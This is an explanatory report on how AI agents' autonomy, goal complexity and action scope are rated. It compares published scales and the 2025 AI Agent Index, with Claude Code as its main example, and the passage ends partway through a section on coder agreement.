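# Expert ratings of how agentic deployed AI systems are, and how far they can be relied on

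## What is an agency rating, and what would make one trustworthy?

An agency rating is a score or level for how independently an AI system works, how complex a goal it can pursue, or how much it can change outside the chat window. Raters read about a product or try it, then compare what they find with written definitions. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) rated 30 prominent products this way in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, an autonomy rating of "L1-L4".

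*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is the source of the scale behind that label. It names each level for the user's role: operator at L1, then collaborator, consultant and approver, and finally observer at L5, where the user can only watch the agent or shut it off. "L1-L4" therefore covers four of the scale's five levels. The coders chose this range because Claude Code has different modes. In plan mode it resembles a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on, it can plan and take several steps, using different tools, without asking anyone.

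Somebody deciding whether to allow Claude Code on a company's machines would also need to know which mode the staff will use, when the coders looked and at what, and whether someone else with the same material would have given the same rating. The answers can matter because some risk procedures take autonomy levels as an input. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers companies a form that maps L1 and L2 to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. The level is one input among several, though L5 alone puts an agent in the top tier. The Index's "L1-L4" rating spans the low and medium tiers, but the form accepts only one level, so the risk officer has to make a choice that the Index's coders left open.

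A rating also depends on when it was made. The Index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025. According to its entry for Claude Code, the product needed the user's permission to run shell commands or edit files. Anthropic then announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. The "L1-L4" rating arguably still fits, since the range already allowed for automatic approval. But someone who installs Claude Code today and keeps the default settings will usually start much nearer the top of that range than someone who did so a year ago.

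### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside the conversation. When asked to fix a failing test, Claude Code can open the relevant files, edit the code, run the test, read the error and try again. A chatbot that only explains how to fix the test is not an agent by this definition.

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent and compared OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that runs unattended through steps a programmer fixed in advance would seem to meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, an assumption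 that any rating with more than two levels also relies on.

A coder is the person, or sometimes the language model, that rates a system using a rubric, which is a set of written definitions and levels. For the Claude Code entry, the coders were researchers, and the rubric for autonomy was the list of five user roles.

Three properties recur in these rubrics. Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person's input or approval. Goal complexity is how far it can break a high-level objective into subgoals and carry them out in order. Moving an application to a new database requires more of this than correcting a typo. Action scope is what the system can change, through which tools and in which environments. For Claude Code, that means the user's files, anything a typed command can reach, and any outside services the user has connected.

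A system can rank high on one of these properties and low on another. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy and a very narrow action scope. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback, which gives it low autonomy and a wide action scope. A single number for how agentic a product is would hide this difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead describe each kind of agent by a profile over four graded dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality.

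Graded scales of this kind are much older than language models. Liu and colleagues trace them to human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined that scale into a model of types as well as levels of automation. The most familiar descendant is the scale of driving levels published by the engineering body SAE. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that the driving levels depend on how bounded the car's environment is, who is responsible for the driving, and who or what takes over when something fails, so a car's level applies to certain roads and conditions.

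The same holds for software. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a certificate can lapse when the agent gains a new tool or moves to a new environment. Users of Claude Code can connect new tools whenever they like, so any level assigned to Claude Code applies only to a particular configuration.

The practice of filling in the same fields for every system comes from a different source, AI documentation. Model cards, for example, are short standard documents in which a developer describes a trained model's intended uses and measured performance. Staufer and colleagues place their Index in this tradition, though developers usually write their own model cards and outsiders wrote the Index.

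### What a coder can look at

Coders have five kinds of evidence to choose from, and each bears on a different fact about the product.

Developer documentation is easy to collect and often precise, but it is the developer's own account and can diverge from the software. According to Anthropic's help page *permission modes*, for example, Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, while auto mode does not routinely stop. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reviews earlier research that found mismatches between documentation and code throughout open-source projects. It also reviews audits of commercial programming interfaces in which many limits on behaviour existed only as prose, which means the software may not enforce them.

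A product's interface is useful evidence of what the developer offers the user, but a rater who relied on it alone could rate the product's highest level of autonomy too low. In Claude Code's terminal interface, for example, a rater can press a key to cycle through the modes and see each mode's label in the status bar. But a rater couldn't tell from the label "accept edits on" that the mode also lets the agent delete and move files in the working directory without asking, as Anthropic's help page explains. The mode that skips nearly all permission checks doesn't appear in the cycle unless the user has already enabled it.

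Source code shows what the software permits. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code suppresses permission prompts for sub-agents that run in the background. A rater would have to read more of the code to learn whether an action that would have triggered a prompt goes ahead or fails. Cihon and colleagues favour code inspection because it costs little, avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the evaluation, and can cover many systems. They concede that it misses some things, such as behaviour that emerges only in complex settings and how an agent adjusts to its user. The latter is a serious omission for Feng and colleagues, who define their levels by the user's role, because code alone does not show how the user and agent will interact.

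Test runs show what the agent does under conditions set by an evaluator. Feng and colleagues outline a test in which the agent first attempts a task alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives it a little help, such as approvals, then more in each later round until the agent succeeds. The evaluator assigns the agent a level based on how much help it needed. The result holds for those tasks and that standby user, and running the agent repeatedly costs money.

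Usage logs show what the agent does, and what people let it do, in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Both groups used the same product but gave it quite different degrees of autonomy in practice. Someone reading only the documentation could not have learned either percentage.

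Logs can also weaken conclusions drawn from other evidence. For example, an approval prompt suggests that a person controls what the agent does, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. Still, a coder who records "user approval required" should treat this as evidence that a prompt exists, not that users review what they approve.

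Developers hold the logs, and outsiders rarely see them. When other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, even Anthropic sees only part of the system, so an action that looks autonomous in its records may later go to a human reviewer.

A comparison in the same Anthropic study shows how much these kinds of evidence can differ, even when both could be taken as measures of "autonomy". The evaluation group METR had estimated from test runs that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models available in Claude Code, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In the logs, even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. The researchers warn against comparing the numbers directly, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and theirs is the time the agent actually ran. They also note that METR tested without human interaction, whereas in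 real use the agent pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it.

The Index's coders used documentation, other public material and, where they could, the interface. They ran no experiments and did not analyse code, even for open-source products. Their "L1-L4" rating is best read as a judgement about what Anthropic claims and offers. It may well also be right about how the product behaves, but the coders did not test this.

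### Reliability and validity

Researchers who study measurement distinguish two ways a rating can go wrong. It can be unreliable, meaning that coders working independently reach different ratings, or invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure the property it is named for.

Coders can agree perfectly and all be wrong if they rely on the same outdated source. Suppose two people rate Claude Code today from a copy of the help pages that they saved a year ago. Both record that the product asks for approval by default, which is no longer true for most new sessions. Adding a third coder with the same copy would make the rating look better supported without making it more accurate.

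In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) gave nine colleagues a companion chatbot called Lita for about a month, then asked them to rate it. On average, they rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale. The logs and source code showed that two of its three memory layers were supposed to merge new observations with old ones but had never done so. The program compared entries by splitting them at spaces, but the entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words. The layer the users rated highest, recall of earlier conversations, did work, and only one of the nine accepted Lita's claim that talking with people was changing it. They were also giving their impressions as users rather than coding with a rubric. Still, they could list what Lita remembered about them at any time, and the list gave no sign that the merging had failed. A coder who tries out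 a product's interface could miss a failure like this for much the same reason.

Coders can also apply a sound concept inconsistently. Cihon and colleagues had three researchers read the source code of ten applications and answer an apparently simple question, "What actions can the system take?", by choosing one of three levels. The researchers agreed less on this item than on any other, with a coefficient of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was partly because developers had added their own tools or brought in other software frameworks, so the researchers had to decide how much of that additional code to examine.

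The raters agreed much better on whether a human was in the loop, but Cihon and colleagues were still uneasy about that item. They were unsure whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They thought the answer might depend on which actions the approval covers, which their three levels did not take into account. So even though the raters were fairly consistent, it is unclear what their ratings measured.

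Claude Code's auto mode is similarly hard to place on the L1 to L5 scale. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and can block them. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issued the request, whether human or AI, so on a strict reading the reviewing model is not the user and its checks do not count as user involvement. A careful rater who follows this definition will therefore give a higher rating than an equally careful one who takes L4 to mean "something has to approve this".

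Agreement between coders is necessary for a trustworthy rating, but not sufficient. If two coders give the same configuration of a product different levels, at least one of them is wrong, or the rubric has no right answer for that case. But coders who agree may still have measured the wrong thing or relied on a poor source. Even a correct rating of how a product is designed to work may not predict well how it behaves once users start approving its requests.

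Any rating like "L1-L4" raises three questions. Would a second coder, working independently with the same rubric, have given the same rating? What evidence did the coders use, and how much of it came from the company that sells the product? And in actual use, do systems with higher ratings do more on their own?

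## What do the scales measure, and do they measure the same thing?

The main schemes overlap, but they don't measure the same thing. Some measure what a system can do, and others measure how much is left for the user to do. Schemes that share a term, such as "autonomy" or "goal complexity", often define it differently. Two careful people using different schemes can therefore give the same product different levels without either making a mistake.

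### Levels named for a role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far the developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They explain their five levels with one example, a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The request, model, tools and computer stay the same across the levels, and only the way the agent works with its user changes.

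At L1 the user plans the work. For example, the user looks for reports, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

At L3 the agent does most of the planning and work but consults the user, for instance about which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over. At L4 the agent consults the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At L5 it produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log of its actions and press an emergency stop but can't otherwise intervene.

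The boundary between L3 and L4 is probably the hardest to apply, because agents at both levels ask the user questions. The levels differ in the kind of question. Before writing a report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues also list the controls an agent must offer at each level, and they assign levels to some existing systems based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

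| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must offer | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user manages the plan, and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | Control can pass in both directions; user and agent share a view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
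| L4 | Approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | Manus, Devin, SWE Agent |
| L5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | Voyager and The AI Scientist, both research systems |

An earlier scale, proposed by Morris and colleagues in *Levels of AGI* (2023), uses some of the same names for the AI's role instead of the user's. It has six levels of autonomy. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool that automates minor parts of a task the human fully controls. At level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantive role only when a human calls on it. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, and at level 4 it is an expert that drives the work while the human gives guidance or handles subtasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

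The names the two scales share are misleading because they refer to different levels. In *Levels of AGI*, "consultant" is level 2, where the AI gives advice when the human asks. On the newer scale from Feng and colleagues, it is L3, and the human gives advice when the agent asks. "Collaborator" is level 3 in *Levels of AGI* but L2 for Feng and colleagues. If a procurement document mentions "consultant-level autonomy" without naming the scale, the reader can't tell whether the consultant is the AI or the human.

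### Properties of the system

Other researchers start from the system. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
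- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the notes. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, could do this to some extent.

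Chan and colleagues set no levels and no threshold above which something counts as an agent. Their list is useful for arguing that one system is more agentic than another, but a coder would have to invent the gradations to score a system with it.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only what they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but not agentic. Of the four items on their list, directness of impact is the closest to autonomy, though they see some overlap with the other three.

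In OpenAI's white paper from the same year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues use a different list. They break "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution, meaning how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human supervision. They give an example of more and less for each component. For instance, a program that plays any board game expertly handles a more complex environment than one that plays only chess. But they, too, define no levels.

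Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define levels from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one for self-driving cars. The table below summarizes three of the dimensions. The "principal" is whoever the agent acts for, usually a person.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task in any domain |
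| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task and can't transfer the skill |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a family of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
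| 4 | Does every task independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works across most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified ones | Does every human cognitive task |

The remaining dimension, efficacy, combines two judgements. The first is whether the agent can change nothing, a little, a substantial and lasting amount, or nearly everything. The second is whether it acts in a simulated, mediated or physical environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts directly on tangible objects.

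An agent that can only observe gets E.0. Every other agent's level is its impact score (1 to 3) plus its environment score (1 to 3), minus one. An agent with substantial impact (2) in a physical environment (3) therefore gets E.4. One step up in impact raises the level as much as one step up in environment, so a robot that can do very little and a program with nearly full control of a simulation both get E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and accept that the relative weights may need adjusting.

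They then give four systems an "agentic profile".

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

A profile is more informative than a single score. Waymo's car ranks above the chatbot on three dimensions and below it on generality, which seems right. A profile would also avoid the argument about whether a factory robot is agentic, since the robot could get a high level for autonomy and a low one for generality.

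Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the profiles themselves. They give a paragraph of reasons for each but report no independent coding, so nobody knows whether other raters would reproduce them. Some scores look easy to dispute. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a goal complexity score of GC.3, which requires a system to be able to break a complex goal into subgoals, yet they say it lacks the reasoning to do this once a goal is complex enough. A stricter coder could choose GC.2. They give AlphaGo the lowest efficacy score above zero because it can affect only the outcome of a game, though they credit it with complete mastery of that game. A coder who took mastery to mean near-total control of a simulated environment would give it E.3.

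The lists also categorize the same properties differently. Shavit and colleagues include the range of goals a system can achieve in goal complexity, so they consider a system that answers questions about both programming and law to have more complex goals than one that only sorts the questions into those two subjects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would count much of that difference as generality.

The schemes differ even more in where they place the ability to work from a vague instruction. Chan and colleagues treat it as a separate characteristic, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it in the top level of goal complexity. Staufer and colleagues, who drew on both works for the AI Agent Index, put it under generality. Two products' "goal complexity" ratings therefore measure different things if they come from different schemes.

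### Whether capability counts

The deepest disagreement is over whether a rating of autonomy should depend on how capable the agent is. Feng and colleagues think it should not. For them, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on simple, well-defined tasks. Shavit and colleagues include capability in their rating, since a system that keeps failing does not "reliably achieve its goals". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also include it, though less explicitly, because their levels concern what a system "can perform" independently.

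In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues argue that better capabilities "unlock" higher levels of autonomy but don't determine which level people choose. Their example is a future in which fully self-driving cars are widely available but people still use cars with no automation, to teach a new driver or because they enjoy driving.

Claude Code users can choose which Claude model it runs on. If someone switches to a weaker model and changes nothing else, the agent still asks for approval at the same points, so its level on the L1 to L5 scale should stay the same. But if it now fails more often, it would rate lower for independent execution on Shavit and colleagues' scale.

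Leaving capability out makes practical sense because developers can decide when an agent has to ask the user, whatever model it runs on, and customers or regulators can set requirements for that decision. But a level that ignores capability gives little idea of what the agent will accomplish. An agent that runs for hours with no means of intervention is L5 even if it accomplishes nothing. Someone choosing a product needs to know both the agent's level and its capability, preferably recorded separately, because an unreliable agent may need more supervision than its design provides.

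Feng and colleagues define an agent's level by how the developer meant it to work, but their standby-user test partly measures how well it works. The test assigns a level according to how little help the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks alone and 95% when the user can approve or reject its proposals. It is L5 with a success threshold of 75% and L4 with a threshold of 90%, although its design hasn't changed. A better model in the same product could also raise its level.

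### One product on every scheme

Claude Code is a convenient product to rate on all the schemes because the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry documents it in some detail. The entry's "L1-L4" rating reflects the product's different modes. To hold the mode fixed, suppose that automatic approval is on and the user asks it to move an old web application to the current version of its software framework.

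Even in this mode, Claude Code asks for clarification as needed, according to the AI Agent Index. It lists the tasks it is working on, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. Claude Code could therefore be rated in at least two ways on every scale below.

| Scale | Deciding criterion | One defensible reading | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 to L5 | Involves the user "only when it reaches a failure or high-risk state" | L4: it keeps working until something blocks it | L2: the user can step in and take over at any point |
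| AI's role, 0 to 5 | Has a substantive role "only when invoked by a human" | Level 2: it starts work only when the user asks | Level 4: once started, it drives the work and the user gives feedback |
| Autonomy, A.0 to A.5 | Needs the principal's input "for critical determinations" | A.3: it asks when the request is unclear | A.4: it can do the whole job alone when the request is clear |
| Efficacy, E.0 to E.5 | Affects the world only "via human intermediaries" | E.3: people decide what happens to the code | E.4: it changes live systems directly |
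| Goal complexity, GC.0 to GC.5 | Success depends on "balancing and sequencing subgoals" | GC.4: one change can break several others | GC.3: it can update the parts one after another |
| Generality, G.0 to G.5 | Masters "a closely related set of tasks" | G.2: Anthropic advertises it for coding | G.3: through code, it can do many other kinds of work |
| Directness of impact | Acts "without a human in the loop" | High: it edits the files itself | Lower: a colleague reviews the code before release |
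| Independent execution | Can "reliably achieve its goals" | High: it usually finishes such jobs | Lower: the company needs it to succeed nearly every time |

On the L1 to L5 scale, a case can be made for rating Claude Code at either L3 or L2. It may ask the user which of two login systems to keep, and asking about preferences like this is typical of L3. The case for L2 is that Claude Code has the controls Feng and colleagues require at that level. The user can stop the agent, edit the same files and hand the work back, and both can follow progress on the task list.

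L4 depends largely on how often the agent asks for help, while L2 depends largely on what the user can do. A product might ask for very little help and still let the user step in at any time. This combination is common in coding tools, but it has no obvious place on the scale. A rubric could give one criterion priority or record a level for each.

A different problem with the efficacy scale is that none of its three environments describes an ordinary computer. Claude Code can alter a company's live database, which is not a simulation. The environment isn't mediated either, because no person has to carry out the change, and a database isn't a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel faced this problem when rating Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose E.3. They described its environment as primarily mediated but acknowledged that the model could shape the world more directly through computer operations.

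A rater who follows that precedent will also give Claude Code E.3, assuming a substantial impact. One who applies the definition literally will reject "mediated" and may choose "physical" as the nearest match, which gives E.4. If the agent is confined to a disposable copy of the application with no network access, "simulated" fits best and the score falls to E.2. Most AI agents on sale today work on computers rather than in factories or on roads, so this gap affects a large share of the products worth rating.

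Translating between the scales is no easier than applying them. To set a minimum level of autonomy for the Index, Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to L2, where the user and the agent share the planning and the work. But a system at A.3 does most tasks independently and needs its principal for critical decisions. That sounds at least as much like L3, where the agent does most of the work and consults the user. Kevin Feng co-wrote both the Index and the L1 to L5 scale, so unfamiliarity can't explain the choice of L2. The two scales probably have no exact conversion because they were built on different questions.

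### Where the differences come from

No published study appears to have scored the same set of products on several of these schemes, so it isn't known how much the results would differ. Lassiter and Bent compare evaluation methods, sorting existing metrics and benchmarks under five dimensions of agenticness, but they don't score products. A study that did so would not be hard to carry out, because the Index's 30 products already have autonomy levels on one scale and a second team could rate them on another.

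Investors have had a similar problem for longer, because the agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings of six agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies from 0.38 to 0.71. They attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement (how agencies assess the same attribute), 38% to scope (which attributes they include) and 6% to weight (how much each attribute counts towards the total).

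The same distinction applies to AI agents, though those percentages don't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme rates generality on its own scale, while the L1 to L5 levels leave it out, so the two differ in scope. Publishing a separate score for each property would make such differences visible but would not remove them.

Ratings can differ even when raters use the same scale. Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research, a Google product that researches a topic and writes a report, at L3 on their five-level scale. Liu and colleagues, whose TrustX ARC framework adopts the same levels, give deep research agents as their example of "autonomous agents" and place most tools in that class at L5. The two ratings don't directly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues were describing a class of tools and not assessing Google's product. Still, a company that rated the product from their general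 description would place it two levels higher than Feng and colleagues did.

Weights matter only when someone combines the properties into a single result. A four-part profile doesn't need them, except within the efficacy score, which weights impact and environment equally. If ESG ratings are any guide, agreeing on what to observe may be more useful than arguing about weights. For agents, that would mean specifying the mode, the connected tools and the task before assigning a level.

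Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect": an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories. Similarly, a coder who already thinks of Claude Code as highly agentic may choose the higher score for each doubtful case in the table above. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored all four dimensions of each system themselves, so we can't rule this out from their profiles. A study could check for this effect by having a different coder score each dimension.

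### What people use the levels for

Feng and colleagues designed their levels partly for use in certification. Under their proposal, a developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which might be a government institute, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, would run its own private tests, then either certify the agent at that level or send the case back for revision.

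A certificate states a maximum level, so some of the ambiguity above is harmless. If a product could defensibly be rated L2, L3 or L4, an L4 certificate covers all three ratings. But the maximum has to hold for every setting the certificate covers. Certifying Claude Code would require deciding how to treat the mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

The certificates would also help evaluators decide what to examine. They might focus on the parts that do the long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent, and on how an L2 or L3 agent decides when to ask for feedback.

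But Feng and colleagues warn against treating an agent's level as a measure of danger. They imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn its own revenue. An L5 agent passes on its own, while an L4 agent fails because it needs a user's approval first. The L5 agent looks riskier, but if a user would approve the request, the two pose similar risks. Anthropic found that users approve the great majority of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that such a user would not be unusual.

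Liu and colleagues turn the levels into risk tiers. Besides picking a level, a company using TrustX ARC scores its agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions. These include what the agent has authority to do, how many systems it can reach, how sensitive its data is and whether its actions are reversible. An agent is high-risk if it is at L5 or scores 3 on any dimension. A low-risk agent must score 1 on every dimension. All other agents are medium-risk.

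The rules also include an average score with a cut-off of 1.5, which Liu and colleagues say helps to separate low from medium risk. As written, the cut-off can't help, because the average can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, and that already rules out the low tier.

The chosen level has little further effect unless it is L5. Choosing L3 or L4 can raise a "borderline" agent from low to medium risk, but it is hard to see which agents would be borderline. One of the twelve dimensions is also called autonomy, and an agent scores 1 on it only if a human must be in the loop for every action. An L3 or L4 agent would normally score at least 2 on that dimension, which makes it medium-risk whatever level the company picked. In the framework's example, an L1 code-completion tool is rated medium-risk because it remembers the session and can see internal source code.

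The Index's "L1-L4" leaves a risk officer to choose a level for Claude Code, but choosing L4 instead of L2 will rarely change its risk tier. Connecting it to another company's service could, because access to third-party systems scores 3 for reach, which is enough to make an agent high-risk. The level affects the tier mainly when raters disagree about whether an agent is L5, as they might with a deep research agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently and get different results, but they report no test of how often this happens.

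## How does the AI Agent Index arrive at its ratings?

The AI Agent Index is the best-known attempt to place real products on the L1 to L5 scale. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues first decided which products were agentic enough to include, then filled in 45 fields for each one, including its autonomy level. For the first edition, a year earlier, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, documented 67 systems but didn't assign them levels.

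### From 95 candidates to 30 products

To find candidates, Staufer and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their research modes, to name the most significant agents available. One prompt asked for systems that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". The searches produced 95 candidates. The researchers compared these with three existing lists, including the 2024 Index, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI in case they had missed something.

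A candidate had to pass all four tests of agency.

| Property | What the product must be able to do | Working test |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user | At least L2 |
| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals | At least three autonomous tool calls, from a high-level instruction |
| Environmental interaction | Change its environment substantially, beyond talking to the user | Write access to a computer, and the ability to choose tools |
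| Generality | Handle underspecified instructions and adapt to related new tasks | None given |

A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a web search. Three calls is a low threshold, since even fixing a failing test usually takes more. Only the number of calls counts, not how they fit together, so an agent could meet the threshold by running three searches on the same question without breaking anything into subgoals. Staufer and colleagues required agents to be "reliably capable" of the three calls, but they ran no experiments, so they must have judged reliability from documentation, demonstrations and some use of the products.

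After this stage, the Index mostly leaves out goal complexity. Its "Autonomy level and planning depth" field contains only one scale, L1 to L5, which rates autonomy. The Index describes action scope in writing but doesn't score it. Readers can therefore compare the 30 products' levels of autonomy, but would have to invent a scale to compare their goal complexity or action scope.

Candidates also had to be important by at least one measure. They qualified if they attracted enough public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), or if their developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies. Finally, the product had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general tasks. Staufer and colleagues put ambiguous cases through full coding before deciding whether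 to include them.

The AI Agent Index excluded GitHub Copilot under its general-purpose test because Copilot is only for coding. It kept Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises for coding, because Claude Code can do many other kinds of work through code. Devin, Replit Agent and SWE-agent were also among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. Feng and colleagues had rated all three on their own scale, so including them would have helped readers check the Index's ratings. Manus is one of the few products that both groups assessed.

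It is unclear how ordinary ChatGPT met the criteria for inclusion. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry rates its autonomy L1-L2 and lists its possible actions as "Text and images returned to user", which doesn't sound like write access to a computer. ChatGPT Agent, the version that can operate a browser, has its own entry. The ChatGPT entry does record support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and perhaps that was enough. Since a product whose range starts at L1 was included, the autonomy minimum of L2 must apply to the top of the range.

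### What changed from the 2024 edition

The 2024 edition used the four characteristics of agency from Chan and colleagues. These have no levels, so Casper and colleagues set the cutoff by comparing systems with ChatGPT-4o. They left out those that were not meaningfully more agentic, such as IBM's WatsonX.

A year later, the Index included ChatGPT and IBM's watsonx Orchestrate. The products had developed, but the criteria had also changed, so their inclusion doesn't show how much more agentic the products had become.

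The older edition was broader in other ways. Of its 67 systems, 18 came from academic projects, and 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use. It also covered robots. Casper and colleagues used their discretion to include unreleased systems from leading companies, such as OpenAI's o3, even though these didn't strictly qualify. The 2025 edition requires systems to be public products that do general-purpose work, so many of these would no longer be eligible.

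Casper and colleagues wrote a card with 33 fields for each system. They chose not to use the cards to score developers, partly because developers might game the scores by disclosing selectively. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues expanded the card to 45 fields. They kept nine fields unaltered, derived 16 from older ones and added 16 new ones. The other four record how a product met the impact criteria, such as its search volume.

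The AI Agent Index's ratings can't show a rise in autonomy over time, because the 2024 edition has no autonomy levels and the 2025 edition rates every product as of the same day. The claim on the Index's home page that "autonomy levels are rising in parallel" with the number of releases may well be true, and Anthropic's later decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code fits it, but the evidence would have to come from somewhere else.

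### Who did the coding

Seven of the 2025 edition's nine authors coded the products. Each was responsible for certain categories of fields (or "specific fields", in the FAccT conference version) across all the products. They developed their instructions through calibration exercises, in which coders usually rate the same cases, compare their answers and rewrite whatever caused confusion. Staufer and colleagues don't report how closely the coders agreed in these exercises.

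Coders were instructed to cite a source for every field, note a product's default settings, mark anything they were unsure of, and record concrete findings rather than interpretations. The last instruction works for a price or a release date but is difficult to follow for autonomy, because no developer states in its documents that a product is at L3, so someone has to judge the level.

At least one other coder reviewed every entry. The team settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries by discussion. It also screened the entries with a language model and invited corrections from the developers.

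### Why 37 discrepancies is not a reliability figure

Thirty-seven entries out of 1,350 is 2.7%, but this doesn't show that the coders agreed 97.3% of the time.

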